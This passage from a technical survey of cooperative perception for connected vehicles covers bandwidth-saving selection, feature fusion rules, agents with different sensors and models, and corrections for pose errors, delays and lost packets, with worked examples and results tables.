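The methods so far assume that messages arrive intact. Semantic communication, as now used for driving, trains feature selection together with transmission over a noisy radio link. *HMS-SCP* (Yeoh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns each selected cell directly into one radio symbol, without first converting it to bits and adding an error-correcting code. Its decoder learns to work with damaged symbols because training includes simulated noise and fading. As the signal weakens, accuracy declines gradually, whereas conventional transmission can fail abruptly.

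HMS-SCP selects 1% of the cells on each of three maps with different resolutions, or 444 symbols per update on OPV2V and 331 on DAIR-V2X. Even with heavy fading and noise as strong as the signal, AP stayed within 3% of the score with complete maps and a perfect link. The symbol counts exclude the positions of the selected cells. Listing 444 positions with a simple code takes about 6,900 bits, or more than 3,000 extra symbols at two bits each. The test also gives little evidence of how HMS-SCP's selection compares with Where2comm's, because the team switched off cell selection in its Where2comm baseline.

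### Reporting what the traffic situation requires

The systems above rank parts of a scene by their value for detection, so a parked car can score highly even if nobody will drive near it. Two systems from September 2026 instead select finished object reports by their relevance to driving.

*Frugal Collective Perception* (Tessier, Monsuez and colleagues, 2026) adapts both what a sender reports and how often. The sender always reports objects highly relevant to a possible conflict, such as a car with a competing claim to right of way. It reports less critical objects only when their state changes enough, and leaves out objects that another vehicle has just reported.

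In a simulated junction with 66 vehicles, adaptive reporting cut the data by 93 to 96% compared with reporting everything ten times a second. Safety margins were similar, and there were no crashes. On slow hardware, fixed reporting at ten times a second overloaded the receivers, which dropped about 80% of the reported objects, while adaptive reporting caused no drops. The researchers deliberately chose processing loads that would expose this overload, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

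The saving means that cars work with older information. On fast hardware, information from peers was 377 milliseconds old on average, compared with 69 for fixed reporting. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.2 metres in 377 milliseconds and 1 metre in 69. The 377-millisecond average includes objects that the system deliberately updates rarely, and the paper does not give a separate figure for critical objects. The simulation did not measure detection accuracy.

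Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, base the choice on what the receiving vehicle has itself reported. A roadside server collects reports from all connected vehicles. For each vehicle, it takes the list of nearby objects and removes those that the vehicle has already reported. It then checks whether any of the remaining objects is on course to come close. If r is the object's position relative to the vehicle and u its relative velocity, their closest approach comes at

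t* = −(r · u) / (u · u),

limited to between 0 and 10 seconds. The server sends the object's state if the distance at that time, ‖r + ut*‖, is less than 5 metres.

Suppose the ego car drives north at 10 metres per second, and a hidden car 30 metres ahead and 30 metres to the right drives west at the same speed. The hidden car's relative position is r = (30, 30) and its relative velocity is u = (−10, −10), so the cars would be closest at t* = 3 seconds, when the distance between them is zero, and the server sends a report. If the hidden car starts 40 metres to the right instead, the two would pass about 7 metres apart and the server sends nothing. Sending nothing is safe only if both cars keep roughly to their current speed and direction.

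One simulation had two cars merging where a building blocked the view. In each encounter, it recorded the shortest time to closest approach that the car's own software calculated. Between 40 and 120 km/h, the median was at most 0.08 seconds without help. With help, it was 3.8 seconds at 120 km/h and higher at lower speeds. The software can calculate this time only once it has data on both cars, so the gain partly measures how much earlier that data was available.

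When the server checked for conflicts ten times a second, most of the benefit remained even when 80% of its messages were randomly lost. With one check a second, the same loss removed almost all the benefit at 100 and 120 km/h. The study does not measure how much data the selection saves compared with forwarding every nearby object. It also does not test detection accuracy, because its cars used simulated object data.

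The two methods could conflict. Under adaptive reporting, a car leaves out objects that it has detected but rates as unimportant or has already reported. The server would treat these objects as missing from the car's view and might send them back.

### What selection by confidence misses

A receiver may not request the data it needs to correct a confident false detection. In the table above, the ego car gives the reflection a score of 0.90, so its request is only 0.10. The peer has a clear view of empty road there, but it is unlikely to send the cell because its object score is only 0.03. Peers rarely send evidence that a place is empty, since empty places get low scores. Missed objects do not cause the same problem. If the ego car's detector misses a pedestrian behind the van, its score there is low and its request is high.

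The same applies to a real object with a badly placed box. *INSTINCT* (2025) points out that confidence scores reflect how credible the classification is, not how accurate the box is. A receiver can therefore correctly detect a car but misjudge where it ends, and still request very little information about it. *Fast2comm* (2025) adds that the confidence map itself may not match the true locations of objects. None of these papers measures how often a receiver fails to request a correction that a peer could have provided. A later section covers the separate problem of whether confidence scores are well calibrated.

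Pooling the two cars' weak evidence might reveal the distant cyclist in the table, but the peer's score for that cell is only 0.15, so the cell ranks third and isn't sent. Selection by confidence mostly sends objects that the sender could already detect alone, which gives up much of the advantage of sharing features over sending finished boxes.

Some results are consistent with this. In a drone benchmark in *CERF* (2026), Where2comm scored 0.514 and 0.442 on the two accuracy measures, almost the same as the 0.514 and 0.436 for exchanging finished detections. V2VNet, which shares full maps, scored 0.538 and 0.469. In the SRA-CP tests, Where2comm also did worse than full sharing on the riskiest objects. Neither test isolates objects that several agents see faintly, so the size of this loss is unknown.

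Lowering the threshold would let through more faint objects, but also more false ones. To limit false detections, the receiver in *CoSDH* (2025) discards peers' low-confidence boxes, which can also remove a faint object that a peer has sent. The network in *FocalComm* (Shenkut and Bhagavatula, 2025) instead masks the objects it has already found and searches the remaining features again, so that collaboration concentrates on the hard cases. The paper reports a strong gain in pedestrian detection on V2X-Real.

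Compression may also remove rare objects first. A codebook is trained to reduce the total error over all cells, so an entry that fits a common car improves many more cells than one that fits a wheelchair. In the earlier example, a rare object with the features (0.6, 0.5) is also closest to (1, 0), so the receiver cannot distinguish it from the object at (0.9, 0.2). CoPLOT has the problem more directly, because its network is trained to score every token outside a labelled box as zero. If nobody labelled fallen cargo, the network learns to leave it out.

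The closest measurement is for distant vehicles. When Yeoh and colleagues stopped peers from sending the finest of the three maps, the share of vehicles detected at 50 to 100 metres fell from 86% to 66% on OPV2V and from 69% to 55% on DAIR-V2X. This experiment does not test rare types of object, and existing datasets make such a test difficult. According to Shenkut and Bhagavatula, V2X-Real is the only public real-world dataset with several agents and enough labels for different classes, including pedestrians. Its classes are vehicles, trucks and pedestrians, so it cannot show whether compression removes an animal or fallen cargo.

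## Merging messages from several agents

After the ego agent converts the incoming features to its own coordinates, it may have several feature vectors for the same cell, one from its own sensor and one from each peer that covers the cell. The decoder takes only one vector per cell, so a fusion rule combines them. The rule also determines how much one wrong peer can change the result.

### Maximum, mean and median

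The simplest rules need no training. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *F-Cooper*, divided space into small boxes called voxels and described each occupied one with 128 numbers. Where two cars have data on the same voxel, F-Cooper compares the two lists position by position and keeps the larger value:

Vⁱ = max(V₁ⁱ, V₂ⁱ), for i = 1 to 128.

F-Cooper merges voxels from two cars by keeping the larger value for each feature, so a merged voxel can mix numbers from both cars. Chen and colleagues reasoned that large values mark the features that matter for detection, and the comparison takes almost no computing time. If the two cars' voxels do not line up, F-Cooper merges the peer's voxel with every ego voxel it touches, which can be as many as eight.

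Taking the mean weights every agent equally, which dilutes information that only one agent has. If one car in four has a value of 0.8 for a pedestrian and the other three have 0, the mean is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.8. Qiao and Zulkernine (2022), in *Adaptive Feature Fusion for Cooperative Perception using LiDAR Point Clouds*, compared the two rules on OPV2V. The mean scored 74.7 AP@0.7 and the maximum scored 79.0, while merging finished boxes scored 78.1. Their own method, which trains one small layer to combine the mean and maximum maps, scored 85.6, higher than much larger fusion networks.

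An example with one number in one cell shows the effect of one wrong peer. Three agents have the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and a fourth wrongly sends 5.0.

| Rule | Three correct values | With 5.0 added | With 50 added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.13 | 1.35 | 12.6 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 5.00 | 50 |

When messages from N agents are averaged, an error of size e in one of them shifts the mean by e/N, so a large enough error can shift it by any amount. Taking the maximum instead passes on a value that is too high in full but discards one that is too low. A higher value may lead the decoder to drop a box as easily as to create one, so a peer can still remove objects as well as add them.

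The median stays within the range of the correct values as long as fewer than half the agents are wrong. But the same four numbers could come from three cars whose view is blocked and a fourth that sees the pedestrian clearly, in which case the median discards the one useful report. A later section gives the measured robustness of mean and median fusion under attack.

### Message passing in V2VNet

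V2VNet also takes a mean, but a network first compares each peer's map with the receiver's. It uses a graph neural network, in which every node holds a state and repeatedly updates it with messages from the other nodes. This graph exists only inside the ego vehicle's computer. Each node stands for one vehicle, and its state hⱼ starts as that vehicle's feature map, which another network has adjusted for the delay in transmission. In each round, node j sends node i the message

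mⱼᵢ = Oⱼᵢ · CNN(T(hⱼ), hᵢ).

T converts the map to i's coordinates. The CNN, a network that processes neighbouring cells together, receives both maps. Oⱼᵢ is 1 where the two fields of view overlap and 0 elsewhere. Node i then updates its state:

hᵢ ← ConvGRU(hᵢ, meanⱼ mⱼᵢ).

A ConvGRU is a gated network. In its standard form, it computes a candidate state c from the agent's old state hᵢ and the mean message, then sets the new state to (1 − z)hᵢ + zc, where the gate z lies between 0 and 1. If z is close to 0 in a cell, the agent largely keeps its own view there.

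The gate can hold back all the peers at once. It cannot single out the wrong one, because it acts on their average. Vadivelu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate and Correct Pose Errors*, saw this equal treatment as a weakness and gave each message a weight:

aⱼᵢ = sⱼᵢ / (α + Σₖ sₖᵢ).

Here sⱼᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 that a network computes from the two maps, and α is a number learned in training. Suppose three peers each send a poor message with a score of 0.05. Without α, each message would get a weight of one third. If α is 1, each gets about 0.04, so the receiver mostly ignores all three. Training on detection and motion forecasting alone produced a much less effective model, so the team also labelled which messages had large position errors and trained the scores on those labels.

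In 2020, V2VNet reached an AP@0.7 of 89.9 on simulated traffic, compared with 68.5 without sharing, 86.3 for merging boxes and 88.5 for pooling raw LiDAR points. Wang and colleagues suggest that V2VNet outperformed raw-data pooling because its network compares the vehicles' maps instead of just combining their points.

### A weight for every place and peer

A single weight per peer cannot reflect that the oncoming car has a good view behind the van and a poor one of the junction. Li, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Distilled Collaboration Graph for Multi-Agent Perception*, therefore gave each peer a separate weight in every cell. Their system, DiscoNet, puts the ego agent's map beside a peer's converted map Fⱼᵢ. A small network reduces the two lists in each cell to one score, and a softmax across the agents turns the scores into weights Wⱼᵢ. The updated map is

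Hᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ ⊙ Fⱼᵢ.

Here ⊙ multiplies all the numbers in a cell by that cell's weight, and the sum includes the ego agent's own map. If the scores in the pedestrian's cell are 0.2 for the ego car and 2.2 for the oncoming car, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. In the van's cell, which the ego car sees well, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Under this rule, a wrong peer's influence depends on its weight. In the four-agent example, the result is 0.62 if the wrong peer has a weight of 0.1 and the others have 0.3 each, but 3.54 if the wrong peer has 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. The receiver computes the weights from the features it has received, so a peer cannot announce a high score as it can in When2com. But a peer can still change both its value and its weight by changing the features it sends.

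DiscoNet's training relies on data that no car would have on the road. A teacher network first learns to detect cars from the pooled raw LiDAR points of all the agents. The student network, which is the one that cars would use, receives only one agent's points and the others' feature maps. Its training loss is

L = Σᵢ [Lᵢ + λD(Hᵢ, Hᵢ*) + λD(Zᵢ, Zᵢ*)].

Lᵢ is the ordinary detection error for agent i. H is the map after fusion, Z stands for the maps in the decoder, and an asterisk marks the teacher's version. D converts the numbers in each cell into proportions that add up to 1, then measures how far the student's proportions are from the teacher's. The constant λ weights this comparison. The teacher provides a target for every cell of the merged map, while detection labels show only whether the final boxes are right. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

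The team tested DiscoNet in simulated traffic with two to five collaborating cars.

| Method | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 45.8 | 42.3 |
| When2com | 45.7 | 41.8 |
| V2VNet | 56.8 | 50.7 |
| Late fusion | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| DiscoNet, trained without the teacher | 57.2 | 52.3 |
| DiscoNet | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Teacher, with everyone's raw data | 63.3 | 60.2 |

DiscoNet closed 83% of the gap between no sharing and the teacher at the looser threshold and 65% at the stricter one, where late fusion was still marginally better. Training with the teacher added 3.1 points at the looser threshold and 1.6 at the stricter one, more than the 1.1 and 0.9 gained by using one weight per cell instead of one per peer. Without the teacher, a plain maximum scored 56.7 and 51.4, less than a point behind DiscoNet trained the same way. The mean was only a point behind the maximum at the stricter threshold,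 so the large gap that Qiao and Zulkernine found between those two rules does not hold everywhere.

### Attention across agents

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *V2X-ViT*, used attention, the same kind of query-and-key matching as in When2com, but applied it separately in every cell and after the features had arrived. At each place, agent i's query meets agent j's key:

sᵢⱼ = kⱼ Wₜ qᵢᵀ / √C.

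C is the number of features in the cell. The matrix Wₜ depends on the type of link, and there are four types because either end can be a vehicle or a roadside unit. A roadside LiDAR usually sits higher and has fewer blocked views than a car's, and the separate matrices mean the network can learn to treat its features differently. In tests with position errors and delays, this version scored 0.601 AP@0.7, compared with 0.548 for attention that treated all agents alike. V2X-ViT also applies attention within each agent's map, over windows of different sizes, which helps with features that arrive slightly out of place.

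V2X-ViT stacks several of these layers, and V2VNet runs several rounds of messages. Both update every agent's map at each layer or round. One peer's errors can therefore enter the honest peers' maps in one update and reach the ego agent through those maps in the next, even if the ego agent gives that peer little weight directly.

More recent work merges messages across agents and time in one step. *CoST* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the merged map from an earlier moment as a late message from one more agent. For each cell, it learns offsets from the cell to a few places in every agent's map and takes a weighted sum of the features there. It can therefore pick up an object that a position error has moved to a neighbouring cell, without comparing every cell with every other.

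The table lists AP@0.7 from the V2X-ViT and CoST papers. V2XSet is a simulated dataset, and V2V4Real is a real-world one. A dash means the method was not in that comparison.

| Method | V2XSet 2022, no errors | V2XSet 2022, with errors | V2XSet 2025 | V2V4Real 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.447 | 0.218 |
| Late fusion | 0.620 | 0.307 | 0.634 | 0.266 |
| F-Cooper | 0.680 | 0.469 | – | 0.354 |
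| V2VNet | 0.677 | 0.493 | 0.754 | – |
| DiscoNet | 0.695 | 0.541 | 0.761 | – |
| V2X-ViT | 0.712 | 0.614 | 0.756 | 0.365 |
| CoST | – | – | 0.814 | 0.440 |

In 2022, the four feature-fusion methods scored within 3.5 points of each other when positions and timing were perfect. The spread grew to 14.5 points with typical position errors of 0.2 metres, heading errors of 0.2 degrees and a delay of 0.1 seconds. F-Cooper lost the most, probably because it takes the maximum value in every cell, so a misplaced copy of a car remains beside the correct one.

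The 2022 ranking did not hold when Tang and colleagues retested the older methods. V2X-ViT came out slightly behind DiscoNet on V2XSet, and on the real V2V4Real recordings it beat the simple maximum by only about a point. CoST's lead is larger, but part of it may come from past frames, which F-Cooper and V2X-ViT do not use. A higher detection score also does not necessarily mean better driving, and a later section covers driving tests of V2X-ViT and F-Cooper.

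### When the numbers mean different things

All these rules work only if each number in a peer's cell means the same thing as the number in the same position in the ego agent's cell. Chen and colleagues explicitly assumed this because they expected all cooperating cars to use the same detection model, but cars from different manufacturers are unlikely to share one.

Two networks with the same design can still produce feature maps that cannot sensibly be averaged. For example, if the third and tenth numbers in every cell of a trained network's map are swapped, and the decoder's weights are swapped to match, the network produces exactly the same boxes, but its maps can no longer be sensibly averaged with the original's. Separate training can produce far more complicated differences. *HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026) found that networks with the same architecture and training dataset can still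 produce incompatible features if they are trained separately. In its tests, one network had trained alone and the other together with its partners, and a list of sensors and software versions would not have revealed the mismatch.

Training all the agents together does not always solve the problem. In *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with one car that had a 64-channel LiDAR. They then added, in turn, a camera car, a car with a weaker LiDAR and a different detector, and a second type of camera car. At each step, they retrained the whole network for each feature-fusion baseline, including HM-ViT, a transformer designed for mixed sensors. The table shows AP@0.7 on their extended version of OPV2V.

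| Method | With a camera car | Plus a second LiDAR type | Plus a second camera type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Late fusion | 0.599 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| F-Cooper | 0.628 | 0.517 | 0.494 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.655 | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| HM-ViT | 0.646 | 0.743 | 0.755 |
| HEAL | 0.726 | 0.812 | 0.813 |

F-Cooper scored more than 11 points below the baseline with no sharing. HEAL is the team's own system. Adding a fourth agent type to it at the last step gained almost nothing, but most test scenes contained fewer than four agents, so the fourth type could seldom help.

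### HEAL retrains the newcomer's encoder

HEAL first trains a group of identical agents together to establish a shared feature space. Its fusion module works at three grid resolutions. At each resolution, a small network estimates how likely each cell in each agent's map is to contain an object, and a softmax across the agents turns these estimates into weights for merging their features.

To add a new type of agent, HEAL freezes the fusion module and the part that produces bounding boxes, then trains only the new agent's encoder, which feeds into them. The frozen parts produce correct boxes only when they receive the kind of features they were trained on, so training makes the new encoder's features match those of the existing agents. Lu and colleagues call this backward alignment. Without it, AP@0.7 for the four agent types fell from 0.813 to 0.662.

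HEAL can add a new type of agent without retraining the existing members, and the newcomer's manufacturer can do the training privately with its own labelled recordings. Each new type took about 3 hours to train on two graphics cards, while HM-ViT needed more than a day for all four types together. For the last type, HEAL trained 7.15 million parameters and HM-ViT trained 83.34 million.

HEAL's lead was less consistent on DAIR-V2X's real recordings. With two different LiDAR detectors, it reached an AP@0.5 of 0.770, compared with 0.709 for V2X-ViT. When one partner used a camera, HEAL led the best alternative by only 0.004 in both tests.

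The manufacturer must also change its own perception system. Its original decoder was trained on the old features, so after retraining the encoder it must either adopt the group's decoder or run two encoders. If the group later trains a new fusion module, every member may have to align its encoder again. These drawbacks follow from the design, and the experiments do not measure them.

### STAMP translates through a common format

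Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP*, leave every agent's encoder and decoder as they are and translate the messages instead. An adapter φᵢ in the sender converts its features to a common format, and a reverter ψⱼ in the receiver converts them to the receiver's own:

Fᵢⱼ = ψⱼ(φᵢ(Fᵢ)).

The common format comes from a separate protocol network, trained first. MPDA, an earlier approach, aligns each pair of agent types, so ten types would need up to 90 one-way translators. With a common format, the same ten types need ten adapters and ten reverters. The format also lets agents with different tasks cooperate, such as one that draws boxes and one that labels the ground. Late fusion cannot do this because the agents' outputs are of different kinds.

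Two errors guide the training. The first is the distance between the translated features and the features the target network computes for the same scene. An exact match may be impossible between a camera and a LiDAR, so the second error measures whether the target network's decoder still produces the correct result from the translated features.

Adding an agent with STAMP took about 1 MB of storage and an average of 2.36 GPU hours, compared with 17.07 GPU hours for existing methods. Gao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of earlier methods on OPV2V and V2V4Real. Unlike HEAL, STAMP needs data of the same scene for both the agent's sensors and the protocol network's, so that it can compare their features. A simulator can easily supply both, but collecting them on real roads may require a car that carries both sets of sensors. Each message also goes through two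 imperfect translations, and the receiver cannot recover any detail that the common format leaves out.

### Adapting on the road, or falling back to boxes

*HeteroPROMPT* (2026) sorts the methods into those that retrain core components, such as HEAL, and those that add interpreters to frozen models, such as STAMP. Recent work has mostly tried to make the interpreters smaller or easier to add. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) trains a small set of additional parameters, called prompts, along with an alignment module. *CoDS* (2025) is meant to remove whatever in a feature reflects only the encoder that produced it and keep the information about the scene. HeteroPROMPT uses the incoming features to choose a matching conversion module, so the sender does not have to disclose its model.

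The methods above all need some training before the cars meet. In *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025), the ego agent trains an adapter during the encounter. For a few frames, it uses the agents' detections as labels and adjusts the adapter until the peer's features produce similar detections. After that, the peer sends only features. This approach needs no joint training or advance knowledge of the peer, but any mistakes in the first detections end up in the training labels.

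HyDRA needs no training for a newcomer at all. Each peer initially sends both its feature map and its finished boxes, and the ego agent runs the features through its own frozen decoder. If the resulting boxes match the ones the peer sent, the two networks are compatible. For each matched pair, the quality score is

q = √(S × IoU),

where S is 1 if the two confidence scores are equal and shrinks as they diverge. With equal confidence and an IoU of 0.81, q is 0.9. HyDRA combines these scores into a softened version of average precision and compares the result with a threshold. Peers above it take part in feature fusion. For the rest, the ego agent merges only the boxes, after using its own reliable detections to correct their positions.

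The check takes 9.4 milliseconds per peer and frame. If the peer reports at least ten objects that both agents can use for the comparison, one frame is enough to keep wrong classifications below 2.5%. Otherwise, HyDRA collects scores over ten frames and merges only boxes in the meantime. When some peers had incompatible features despite an identical architecture, HyDRA achieved an AP@0.7 nearly 25% higher than late fusion with every peer.

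HyDRA's score measures whether the ego agent can read a peer's features, not whether they are correct. A peer that reports a nonexistent car in both its features and its boxes would pass. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume that all peers are cooperative.

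## Misplaced, late and lost messages

A fusion rule works only if a peer's features land in the right cells. They land in the wrong cells if the peer misestimates its own position or heading (a pose error), or if an object has moved since the peer recorded it. Sometimes part of a message never arrives. These problems can all occur with honest peers; a later section covers attackers who delay messages on purpose.

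### How far an error moves an object

The effect of a heading error grows with distance. If a peer's heading is off by 0.6 degrees, an object 50 metres from it appears shifted by 50 × tan 0.6°, or about 0.52 metres, at right angles to the line of sight. If the object is a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the peer sees it from behind, the shift is sideways and lowers the IoU to (2 − 0.52) / (2 + 0.52), or about 0.59, so the box counts as wrong at AP@0.7. If the peer saw the car from the side, the same shift would run along the car's length and the box would still count as correct.

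A detection can be shifted sideways by at most 0.35 metres and still pass at the 0.7 overlap threshold, and a heading error of 0.6 degrees shifts it that far at a distance of only 34 metres. The shift from a heading error grows with distance, whereas an error in the peer's position shifts everything it reports by the same amount. When Tang and colleagues added both kinds of error to the simulated V2XSet data, heading errors degraded CoST, their system for merging messages across agents and time, more than position errors did.

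Delay misplaces only moving objects. A car crossing at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds and 7.5 metres in 500. Its box can shift at most 0.79 metres along the car's length and still meet an IoU threshold of 0.7, so it fails after 53 milliseconds. After 500 milliseconds, the old box no longer touches the car. If only the peer can see the car, the ego agent then has a false detection where the car was and misses the car where it is now. A later section covers how such errors affect driving.

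### Correcting a peer's position from shared objects

If two agents detect the same parked van in slightly different places, the difference is a clue to the pose error. *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in its system, CoAlign. Suppose the oncoming car's boxes for the van and for the car at the junction both lie 0.5 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the left of the ego car's boxes. Moving the oncoming car's reported position by the same amount in the opposite direction lines up both pairs. It also corrects the position of the pedestrian behind the van, whom only the oncoming car can see.

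In CoAlign, each agent sends its pose, its boxes and its feature map. Every box comes with the detector's estimate of its own uncertainty, σ, for each of the two position coordinates and the heading. The ego agent groups nearby boxes from different agents into objects. It then compares where agent j detected object k with where j should have detected it, given the current estimates of both their poses. With eₓ, e_y and e_θ as the differences in position and heading, the ego agent looks for the poses that minimise

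E = Σ (eₓ²/σₓ² + e_y²/σ_y² + e_θ²/σ_θ²),

summed over all pairs of an agent and an object it has detected. The ego agent keeps its own pose fixed and adjusts those of the peers and objects. Finally, it uses the corrected poses to convert the feature maps.

Dividing by σ² gives uncertain boxes less weight. For example, if three shared objects give corrections of 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0 metres along one axis, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 metres, a plain average would move the peer by 1.03 metres, while the weighted average moves it by 0.58. This protection fails if the detector assigns low uncertainty to an inaccurate box, or if the ego agent has matched two different cars as the same one. The method also needs objects that both agents can see, and an empty road may have none.

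CoAlign's correction step needs no training, so it doesn't require true poses, unlike the earlier method by Vadivelu and colleagues. The table shows AP@0.7 on the simulated OPV2V data. The column headings give the standard deviation of the random errors, which were drawn from a normal distribution. About a third of the errors along each axis are larger than this value.

| What the agents share | No error | 0.2 m, 0.2° | 0.4 m, 0.4° | 0.6 m, 0.6° |
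|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Boxes | 90.7 | 49.0 | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Boxes, corrected poses | 89.9 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 65.7 |
| Boxes, corrected and weighted by uncertainty | 90.3 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| Feature maps | 91.4 | 86.0 | 79.9 | 76.8 |
| Feature maps, corrected and weighted | 91.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 86.8 |

With pose errors of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees, sharing uncorrected boxes was worse than sharing nothing. The correction recovered most of the loss, but at the highest error level the corrected boxes still scored below a lone agent. Feature maps were much less affected by the errors, even without correction. The team had trained the models with errors of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees, and the network also merges coarser versions of the map, in which a shift of half a metre matters less. With accurate poses, the correction lowered the score by a fraction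 of a point because it introduced small errors.

Overall, CoAlign cut the median pose error by three quarters. Ignoring the reported poses would be a poor alternative. MASH, an earlier method that matches places in the agents' data without using their poses, scored 19.8 at every error level in the same tests.

### Predicting what has moved since the recording

A late message needs a different repair, because each object has moved by a different amount. In *Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception*, Lei, Ren and colleagues (2022) present SyncNet, a module that predicts what the peer's feature map would look like now. It keeps the last three maps from each peer and feeds them to a recurrent network together with the ego agent's current features. The network advances the peer's map one frame at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, until it reaches the present. A second branch predicts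 the fusion weights in the same way, so cells with unreliable predictions can count for less.

For short delays, the old map may be more accurate than the prediction. SyncNet therefore mixes the two in every cell:

F = M × F_predicted + (1 − M) × F_old.

Another small network uses the two maps and the length of the delay to set M between 0 and 1. If a feature has an old value of 0.2 and a predicted value of 0.8, an M of 0.25 gives 0.35 and an M of 0.9 gives 0.74.

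The team tested delays of 0.2 to 2 seconds (one to ten frames) on simulated traffic recorded at five frames per second. Without compensation, DiscoNet performed worse than a lone agent at long delays. With SyncNet, it still outperformed one at every delay tested, and AP@0.5 improved by up to 15.6%. But a car at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in two seconds, almost half the width of the 64-metre square in which the researchers scored detections. SyncNet also cannot predict a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van after the peer's last recording.

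*Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (2023) introduced CoBEVFlow, which moves the old features instead of generating new ones. It estimates a motion vector for each place on the map and shifts the features there by that vector. When the message is 500 milliseconds late, the correct vector is 7.5 metres long for the crossing car and zero for a parked van.

With feature flow, the prediction starts on the sender's side. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes FFNet as using consecutive frames from roadside cameras to derive a function for how the features change over time. The car can then use this function to calculate the features at the current time. In the simplest such function, each feature changes at a constant rate, so a feature that was 0.2 at recording and rises by 1 per second would be 0.5 after 300 milliseconds.

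In *CoopTrack*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much flow prediction helps when data arrives late. In their system, a roadside unit sends a car a short list of features for each object instead of a map, and the car uses them to track objects from frame to frame. They used real camera recordings and artificially delayed the roadside data. Without flow prediction, a delay of 500 milliseconds lowered mean AP (mAP) by 15.3% and AMOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, by 31.8%. With flow prediction, the losses were 3.8% and 6.8%. Tracking probably suffers more because a misplaced object can also lose its link to the same object in earlier frames. Even without flow prediction, the delayed system should still detect far more than the car alone, since mAP was 0.356 with cooperation and 0.110 without.

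CoopTrack was also sensitive to errors in the rotation between the car and the roadside unit. Its scores hardly fell when only the network that aligns the two sets of features received the wrong rotation, but they fell sharply when the errors also affected the three-dimensional position attached to each object. A network can apparently learn to tolerate some misalignment in features, but a wrong coordinate directly misplaces the object.

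CoST gives the delay to its merging network as an input and has no separate prediction step. Tang and colleagues tested it on the real V2V4Real recordings with an artificial delay of 100 milliseconds and report a score of 66.03, labeled AP@0.7. The score is almost certainly AP@0.5, because without delay CoST scored 71.0 at that threshold and only 44.0 at 0.7. If so, the delay lowered CoST's score by about 5 points, to about the same as V2X-ViT's score of 66.2 without any delay.

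### Filling the gaps left by lost packets

A radio link splits a large message into packets. If each packet carries about 1,500 bytes, a 128 kB feature map needs about 85 packets and a list of 50 boxes needs two. If the link loses 1% of packets at random and does not resend them, the list arrives complete 98% of the time and the feature map only 43% of the time. A receiver of feature maps therefore has to handle incomplete ones routinely.

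*Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (2023) presents V2X-INCOP, which uses earlier frames to fill in missing information. Its prediction network combines past features at several resolutions and adapts to the state of the connection. Averaged over different rates of packet loss, the system's gain over a lone agent was 14.06% on OPV2V, 13.9% on V2X-Sim and 12.07% on the real-world DAIR-V2X recordings. These averages do not show how much of the gain remained at the highest loss rates.

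Loss can also amount to delay. If a peer sends ten messages a second and three in a row are lost, the receiver's newest data is 300 milliseconds older than it should be. V2X-INCOP leaves delay for future work, although a receiver missing several messages in a row faces much the same prediction problem that SyncNet addresses.

CoST can fill gaps in the data it receives with the memory of earlier frames it already uses to save bandwidth. Senders normally transmit only the features of new, changed or important objects, which cuts the data about 60-fold, and the receiver takes the rest from memory. In tests that dropped a share of the transmitted features at random, CoST lost less accuracy than the methods it was compared with. Scattered losses are probably easier to repair than the loss of a whole message, because the neighbouring features survive.

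### Added noise and real error

The delays and most of the pose errors in these tests are artificial. To simulate a delay, the researchers pair the ego agent's current recording with an older one from the peer, which leaves out the irregular timing of a busy radio channel. The simulated datasets contain exact positions, so the researchers have to add all the pose error themselves.

Real recordings can already contain pose errors. Tang and colleagues point out that V2V4Real does, which would make the effect of added noise hard to see, so they added noise to simulated data instead. Existing errors might also explain why added noise did less damage on DAIR-V2X than on OPV2V. With noise of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees on DAIR-V2X, CoAlign's AP@0.7 fell from 60.4 to 57.0, and that of DiscoNet, which has no pose correction, fell from 58.3 to 56.6. CoAlign's lead was then 0.4 points, compared with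 13.5 on OPV2V.

Added noise may also differ from real errors in how it varies over time. Researchers usually draw each error independently, so the errors average out. A satellite fix between tall buildings can be off in the same direction for many seconds, and averaging over past frames would not remove such an error. Lu and colleagues tested CoAlign on a distribution with more large errors than the one used in training, and the scores barely changed, but this test did not cover errors that persist over time.

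### Why two repairs can fail together

On the road, a message can be both late and misplaced. Correcting the pose first and then predicting the motion is difficult because each step is affected by the error that the other is meant to remove.

Suppose a peer's message is 100 milliseconds old and the objects both agents can see are mostly cars moving forward at 15 metres per second. The peer's boxes for these cars lie 1.5 metres behind the ego car's. A pose correction that ignores the delay treats this gap as a position error and shifts the peer's whole map forward by up to 1.5 metres, including a pedestrian behind a van. Motion prediction then moves the cars forward by another 1.5 metres to compensate for the same delay.

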